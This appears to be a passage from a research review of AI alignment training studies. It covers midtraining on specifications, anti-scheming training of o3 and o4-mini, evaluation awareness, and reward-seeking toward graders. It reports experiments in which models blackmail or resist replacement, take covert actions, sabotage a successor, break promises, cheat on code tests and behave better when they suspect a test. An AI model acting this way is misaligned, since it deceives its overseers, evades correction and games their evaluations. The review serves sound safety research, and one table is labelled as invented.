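Seven of the twelve effects are positive with intervals that exclude zero, but only Gemma and Granite show the effect for both values. Each result comes from one training seed, and Baines and colleagues had to reconstruct some of the data, so part of the inconsistency may be due to the reproduction.

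The agentic experiment matters more for safety. Li and colleagues wrote a specification about self-preservation that explains why an AI should accept being replaced and why good ends don't justify harmful means. They midtrained two models on documents about the specification, fine-tuned them on single-turn conversations, and tested them as email agents facing replacement. The comparison method, based on the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, used the same kind of conversations with reasoning traces but no midtraining. The table gives misalignment rates averaged over four seeds. The last row shows what Baines and colleagues measured when they tested the released midtrained models.

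| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Deliberative alignment baseline | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |
| The same, measured again | 3% | 11% |

Unlike the fine-tuning conversations, the test involves tools and a long context, the model has to discover its chance to misbehave, and behaving well means accepting its own replacement. The test is closer to the midtraining documents, which discuss the same temptation. The result is therefore good evidence that training transfers from discussing a problem to acting on it, but not that it transfers to an unfamiliar kind of problem.

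Midtraining made a very large difference to Qwen2.5, which is not a reasoning model. On Qwen3, a reasoning model, the baseline already did well. Baines and colleagues also measured 14% for the baseline, so midtraining led by only about 3 points.

Midtraining's lead also shrank as fine-tuning data increased. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. On Qwen3, midtraining gave the same result with about a tenth of the conversations. But at the largest dataset sizes, fine-tuning with traces caught up, and both methods came close to zero. This experiment used one seed, and a harder test might still show a difference. On present evidence, midtraining greatly reduces the fine-tuning data needed, but it may add little for a developer who already has many good reasoning examples.

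### Why OpenAI found so little effect

OpenAI had published a less encouraging result two months earlier. It trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents (roughly 340 million tokens) about AIs that face a choice and behave well. It trained a second copy on documents about AIs that behave badly, and a third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

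The effect weakened as the tests became less like the training documents. On multiple-choice questions about similar fictional situations, the three models ranked in the expected order. On most chat tests, the model trained on documents about good AIs and the one trained on documents about bad AIs scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third. On average, the three models were indistinguishable on the agentic tests, which checked for covert actions and for cheating on impossible programming tasks.

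| | Li and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discussions of a specification and its reasons | Fictional scenarios in which AIs choose well or badly |
| Amount | 41 million tokens | About 340 million tokens |
| Models | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B | One model about the size of o4-mini |
| Later training | SFT on conversations that follow the specification | SFT and RL for reasoning, without safety data |
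| Agentic tests | An AI facing replacement | Covert actions and cheating at code |

The biggest difference is probably the fine-tuning after midtraining. In Li and colleagues' experiment, neither midtraining alone nor fine-tuning alone worked nearly as well as the two together. OpenAI deliberately left out the fine-tuning to isolate the effect of the documents, so the results don't contradict each other.

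The tests may explain some of the rest. OpenAI's chat tests included a version of the blackmail scenario, one of only two tests on which documents about good AIs and documents about bad AIs had clearly different effects. The model trained on documents about good AIs behaved better than the other model in that scenario, but worse on the second test, a benchmark of concern for human well-being. OpenAI suggests that documents about misconduct may simply make the subject more prominent, which would help a model learn good behaviour later.

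OpenAI's result is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that training on stories reduced misalignment without any fine-tuning aimed at it. But Anthropic tested its model after a small amount of chat training, while OpenAI tested its model after a full course of reasoning training. The effect of the stories might have faded after the same reasoning training.

### Whether the behaviour survives later training

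Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of their documents persists through RL, but this RL rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Later training that pushes the other way is a harder test, and it can happen by accident when a programming environment rewards cheating.

Baines and colleagues studied a mild version of this. They invented a shipping business in which an AI assigns crews to voyages, and midtrained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules for assigning them. The fine-tuning examples were ambiguous because the crew that the charter required was also the cheapest. In later cases where the charter required a more expensive crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The team then changed 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, to favour the cheapest crew over the charter, and the rate fell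 to 13%.

This is less surprising than the ratio makes it look, because the other 98% of the examples fit both motives and only those 164 showed the model which to follow. Even so, real training data is likely to contain a few such examples. In conversation, the altered model could still recall the charter and claimed to put rules before profit about as often as before, so chat questions would not have revealed the change.

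The agentic result held up somewhat better. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of the fine-tuning responses with ones that broke the specification, the midtrained Qwen2.5's misalignment rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model without midtraining. When they replaced 20%, the midtrained model's misalignment reached 67%, about the level of a model with no alignment training.

They also fine-tuned on examples of five of the charter's rules and described two others only in the midtraining documents. The 110-billion-parameter model followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model followed them 37% of the time with the documents and 26% without. Describing a rule in documents helped the models follow it, but much less than fine-tuning on examples did.

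In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (November 2026) applied much stronger pressure by rewarding a model for breaking rules it had been trained to follow. They first trained OpenAI's reasoning model gpt-oss-20b to follow a constitution with rules against causing harm, lying and gaming evaluations. This training had three stages: synthetic documents, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on responses that followed the constitution, and reinforcement learning (RL) with a judge that rewarded following it. They call the model produced by these three stages a character-trained model.

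One experiment used RL to reward models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Halfway through this training, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests in this form, compared with 82% for the original gpt-oss-20b. By the end, the two rates were about the same. The delay was about as long for a model trained without the rule against harm, so it didn't come from that rule in particular.

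Character training had a larger effect on the traces. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the character-trained models argued that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a home-made blade was only a small weapon. The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. Character training had taught the models to consult their rules, and the opposing RL taught them to argue that the rules didn't apply. These arguments could help a monitor that reads the traces, but on one of two programming tests, monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' cheats than of the original model's.

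The programming experiment also tested transfer from chat to agents. Character training alone had reduced cheating on single-turn writing tasks but not on a benchmark of agentic programming. In RL environments that rewarded cheating, the character-trained models learned to cheat at programming too. The researchers then mixed in questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a metric, and rewarded good answers, but the models cheated on code as much as before.

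Some effects of the character training did last, in behaviours that the RL did not reward. On the single-turn writing tasks, the character-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model after the same RL. After the RL on harmful requests, lying rose in the original model but hardly rose in the character-trained ones. This suggests that Anthropic's gains persisted because nothing rewarded the opposite behaviour.

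Khursheed and colleagues also compared constitutions that gave different reasons for the same rules, or none, and found little difference. Li and colleagues had found that adding reasons to a list of rules cut the rate at which Qwen2.5 twisted its policies to justify harm from 20% to 2%, while adding more detailed rules cut it only to 12%. But their reasons explained the thinking behind each rule, whereas one of Khursheed and colleagues' constitutions derived the rules from loyalty to America and another said only that the constitution assigned them. It is not very surprising that these reasons added little.

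The November experiments used one 20-billion-parameter model and one character-training run per constitution. The opposing RL was deliberately extreme. One experiment rewarded harmful answers in half of each batch, and the other made cheating possible in every programming environment. A developer's accidental mistakes would probably be rarer, and nobody has measured how rare they must be for the earlier training to keep its effect.

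## Unseen kinds of misconduct and models that recognise a test

No developer can list every way in which an agent might misbehave, so safety training also has to work on kinds of misconduct it never covered. Apollo Research, which examines AI models for signs of scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend), tested this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). The researchers didn't think current models could scheme in a sustained way, so they measured a simpler behaviour, covert actions, in which a model lies, hides what it has done or leaves out important information to reach a goal.

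### Training against one kind of covert action

The researchers further trained the released versions of o3 and o4-mini with deliberative alignment, using a specification about a page long. Its first principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception.

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, described the set-up in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (2025). Each main training environment gave the model a task and a rule, and the model could complete the task only by breaking the rule. For example, an agent might have to correct a record that it could open only with a password it was forbidden to use. The right response was to stop and report the problem, but the original models often broke the rule in secret. Since a model could also get full marks by refusing every task, the team added nearly identical environments in which an honest solution existed and the model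 had to find it.

Covert actions in the training environments fell to about zero. The team then ran 26 other evaluations, with more than 180 environments, according to The Decoder. These evaluations covered sabotage, false reports, reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task) and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). One used scenarios based on real cases of deception by models.

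| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13.0% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Traces that mention a test | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

A roughly 30-fold reduction in kinds of misconduct that the training left out is a very large effect. Six people spent several days reading the traces of all flagged runs, and they counted a run only if its trace showed a clear intention to deceive. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser count might double every figure, leaving the ratio unchanged. One weakness is that the training selected examples partly for what their traces said. If that selection made the models less likely to write down a deceptive motive, the count would fall even where behaviour stayed the same.

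In some of the remaining failures, the model reasoned as though it had never seen the specification. In others, it cited a rule and then broke it. Very occasionally it made up a rule, such as by citing the first principle as an instruction to lie. Hobbhahn compared some of o3's reasoning, especially before the training, to motivated reasoning, in which the model argues that the current case is an exception. He also said it wasn't always clear why the behaviour survived in one environment and not in another, so a few environments may have rates much higher than the average.

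### A hidden goal and more training

The team also tried the anti-scheming training on a copy of o4-mini that they had first trained to covertly sabotage its successor, "GPT-5", in simulated scenarios. The sabotage training had also made the model more likely to take covert actions unrelated to GPT-5. The anti-scheming training suppressed both the sabotage and the secrecy. In some runs the model still sabotaged GPT-5 but announced it beforehand and emailed people about it afterwards. By searching deliberately, the researchers could still find scenarios in which it sabotaged GPT-5 covertly.

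This is encouraging, but it was an easy case. The team had trained the goal into the model shortly before training against it, and such a goal may be shallower than one that develops over a long RL run. They also did nothing to make the model resist the second round of training.

In another experiment, o4-mini received anti-scheming training and then RL on coding and other capabilities, which used more than 100 times as much compute. During the RL, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the 8.7% measured before the anti-scheming training. The share of traces that cited the specification fell from 81.5% to 65.8%, and the model began to treat the principles a little more like suggestions. This RL was not designed to reward covert actions, so it is a milder test than Khursheed and colleagues' RL, which rewarded rule-breaking.

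### From a low test rate to good conduct in use

A developer who sees 0.4% would like to conclude that the model will rarely act covertly in ordinary use. That takes at least five premises:

1. The count catches most covert actions.
2. The tests differ enough from the training that the model can't pass by repeating what it practised.
3. The tests cover the kinds of misconduct and temptation that the model will meet in use.
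4. The model behaves the same way when it does not think it is in a test.
5. Nothing that happens to the model afterwards, such as further training, undoes the behaviour.

The study gives good support for the second premise and some for the first and last. The third premise is less certain, because most scenarios took only five to ten steps, and an agent that works for days may face other temptations.

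The weakest assumption is that the model behaves the same outside a test, since adding more tests of the same sort can't support it. Hobbhahn describes two policies that would both produce the low rates. A model might have learned not to deceive, or it might have learned to recognise deception tests and be honest in them.

Test awareness is a model's recognition that it is in an evaluation. The researchers counted it only when a model clearly stated in its reasoning trace that the scenario might be a test of something like alignment or honesty, and ignored vaguer remarks about a "simulation". After anti-scheming training, test awareness roughly doubled in o3 and rose sixfold in o4-mini. It rose more, from 2.0% to 20.6%, between an early and a late checkpoint of an experimental OpenAI run that trained only capabilities. So anti-scheming training is not the main source of test awareness, and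 a model may already have a good deal of it when safety training begins. Apollo later found stated awareness in 54% of runs with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, or 80% by a slightly looser definition.

To find out whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour, the team edited o3's traces and let the model continue from there. When they removed remarks about being in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted such remarks into traces that had none, the rate fell from 24% to 18%. (The transcript of the talk calls these figures rates of awareness, evidently by mistake.) Both results suggest that o3 acts covertly less often when it thinks it is being tested, so tests could understate how often it does so in real use.

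### How much of the improvement awareness could explain

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* acknowledges that greater awareness may confound the results. The comparison before and after training is confounded because the training changed two things at once, the model's conduct and how often it recognises a test. Let a be the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, c₁ the rate of covert actions in those runs and c₀ the rate in the others:

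measured rate = a × c₁ + (1 − a) × c₀

In ordinary use, where a should be small, the rate that matters is c₀ after training.

Stated awareness alone can explain very little of the 12.6-point drop in covert action. Suppose that o3 never acts covertly when it mentions a test, and that the training only raised the share of responses that mention one (a) from 2.3% to 4.5%. Then the rate of covert action in the other responses (c₀) was 13.0 / 0.977, or 13.3%, before training, and the measured rate afterwards would be 0.955 × 13.3, or 12.7%, a drop of only 0.3 points. For test recognition to explain the whole drop, o3 would have to recognise 97% of the tests after training, nearly always without saying so.

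The edited traces also suggest a limit to how much awareness of a test can explain. Remarks about a test lowered the rate by a quarter in one experiment and by just under half in the other. If every run had such a remark and the effect were always the larger of the two, a starting rate of 13% would fall to about 7%, not 0.4%. This is consistent with Hobbhahn's view that awareness explains part of the improvement but very probably not all of it.

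These results don't establish the rate in use, though, because the training may have strengthened the link between recognising a test and behaving well. If the trained o3 recognised 90% of the tests without saying so and was always honest in those, a measured rate of 0.4% would mean a rate of 4% in the tests it didn't recognise (c₀). That would still be a real improvement on the original model, but ten times the measured rate.

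### Estimating the confound

One way to estimate c₀ is to write each scenario in two versions, with the same temptation but with test-like features in only one, and to run both before and after training. Here are invented results:

| | Test-like version | Realistic version |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13% | 16% |
| After training | 0.4% | 4% |

The gains are 12.6 and 12 points, so a transfer gap calculated from them would be close to zero, but the remaining rate is ten times as high in the realistic version. When rates are this low, researchers should report the remaining rate as well as the gain. They also need many runs, because if a model takes no covert action in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 0.4% therefore takes about 750 runs.

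A rewrite may change more than the test-like features, for instance by making the temptation weaker. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of open models, therefore recommends null controls as well as rewrites in the style of real use. A null control could be a rewrite that changes the wording but keeps the test-like features. The study's six measures of awareness were barely correlated. They formed three loosely connected groups: detecting tests in behaviour, representing them internally, and reacting to safety-related framing. A model that doesn't remark on a test may therefore still show another kind of awareness.

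Researchers could also repeat the trace edits on the trained model, with neutral edits of the same length as a control. But editing can remove only what the model has written. Changing the internal activations that represent a test might also reach awareness of a test that the model doesn't write down, though researchers would need to check for side effects on harmless tasks.

### Models that side with their grader

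A model might also behave well because it has learned to do whatever its grader rewards, the grader being the automatic process that scores its output. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking and measure it by changing what a model believes about its grader:

1. They generate thousands of documents, such as memos and news articles, which say that the grader rewards one behaviour and that another authority, such as the developer's leadership, wants the opposite.
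2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They give both copies the same tasks, without mentioning the preferences, and measure how often each copy shows the behaviour.

If R is the rate of behaviour f:

gap = R(grader wants f, leadership wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, leadership wants f)

A positive gap means the model sides with its grader. The documents describe what the authorities want and never how AI models act, so the model has no example to copy. The team made the authorities conflict because, in earlier trials with documents about only one authority, models assumed the others agreed with it. They used fine-tuning to instil the beliefs because a model that reads them in its prompt may treat the prompt as a test.

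They applied the method to four checkpoints from a capabilities run of o3 without safety training. The first and last were the two between which stated test awareness had risen from 2.0% to 20.6%. On coding style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, later checkpoints sided more often with the grader against users, leadership and an invented EU law. Preferences among users, leadership and the law changed much less.

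The team then tested honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it needs that tool to finish the job. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
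| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the notable result is the fall to 9% once it believed that its grader rewarded honesty, even though it also believed that its developer's leadership wanted the opposite. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave a similar pattern. In a separate experiment, gpt-oss-120b sided with its grader much more after RL had taught it to cheat on coding tests. The average gap on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 points.

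The evidence that RL causes this is still thin. It comes from one RL run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the checkpoints are not the o3 that OpenAI released. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the method to the open model Olmo 3 before and after RL and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret, because they had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. Either Olmo's training didn't produce reward-seeking or the replication failed to detect it.

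A model that thinks about a grader does not necessarily obey it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, on OpenAI's alignment blog, that reasoning about how a scenario is graded or overseen increased during capabilities RL in alignment tests, capability tests and games. In a discussion under the critical post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, their side replied that such reasoning does no harm in itself and that successful reward hacking stayed very rare over the same period.

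### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

The usual remedy for poor transfer is to train in more varied environments, so that the model is less able to rely on the quirks of a few. This may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what its grader will reward gets the top score in every new environment, and training therefore doesn't discourage the behaviour.

Variety may even help reward-seeking along. *Physics of RL*, a post by one of the researchers on the covert-action study, sets out a toy model. Let p be the probability that the model reasons about its reward on a given task, s₁ its average score when it does and s₀ its average score when it doesn't:

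expected reward = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀

If s₁ is higher than s₀, RL raises p. But s₀ also rises as the model learns tricks specific to each environment, and if s₀ catches up with s₁ quickly enough, reward-seeking stays rare. Suppose a run has 10,000 updates. Split evenly over 10 environments, they give the tricks for each one 1,000 updates of practice, but over 1,000 environments they give only 10. A habit of working out what the grader rewards gets all 10,000 in both cases, if practice in one environment carries over to the rest. In the toy model, reward-seeking takes over when the number of environments exceeds a critical value, which is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start.

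That result assumes that reward-seeking starts with an advantage and transfers at least as well as local skills do. The post presents both assumptions as untested. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, addresses the wider question of why some traits spread during RL. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the team tested it on several RL pipelines. Such measurements could be used to test arguments about how traits spread, which have so far been mostly qualitative.

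Separate evidence supports the idea that this kind of selection governs RL. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how a behaviour will spread from how common it is before RL and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. With one constant fitted on a single run, its equation for reward gains gave predictions that correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains over 318 runs. A companion equation for behaviours predicted whether a given kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common under different reward functions. These results do not show that reward-seeking in particular will prevail. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as one of a family of motivations that training could favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

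Honesty is also a strategy that works in every environment, as long as every grader rewards it. But in environments where an undetected lie scores higher than an honest report of failure, RL pushes the model towards reward-seeking rather than honesty. How many such environments it takes to make a model reward-seeking is unknown. Hobbhahn regards this as one of the main questions for research on scheming, and suspects that developers' current training sets contain many such environments.

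### Broad transfer and good values

When training on a narrow set of prompts improves behaviour on dozens of unfamiliar tests, it is natural to infer that the model has acquired good values. But several things that a model might have learned would give the same scores:

| What the model has learned | Held-out tests | Use with no sign of a test | Belief that the grader rewards deception |
|---|---|---|---|
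| Not to deceive | Honest | Honest | Honest |
| To be honest when it recognises a deception test | Honest, if it recognises them | Unknown | Depends on whether it sees a test |
| To do what its grader rewards | Honest, if it thinks the grader wants that | Depends on what it imagines a grader would want | Deceptive |

More held-out tests only add to the first column, where all three policies can look alike. If the toy model in *Physics of RL* is right, varied training could produce a model that follows graders in general, which would also do well on a broad range of tests.

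This affects some of the earlier results more than others. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared their beneficial-trait model with a baseline that had as much RL, so a general rise in test awareness should largely cancel out. Anything the added conversations taught the model about graders would not cancel out. A model that had learned that graders reward truthfulness could improve on many of the same evaluations. This objection applies less to the advice conversations that Kutasov and colleagues used, because supervised fine-tuning uses no grader. Still, a model that already tried to satisfy graders could treat such examples as information about what graders reward.

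Højmark and colleagues cite a finding from the covert-action study that anti-scheming training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. Researchers could test this worry directly with Højmark and colleagues' own method, by fine-tuning o3, with and without the anti-scheming training, on documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost. If the version with anti-scheming training still kept its promises, that would be much better evidence of honesty than another low score on a held-out test.
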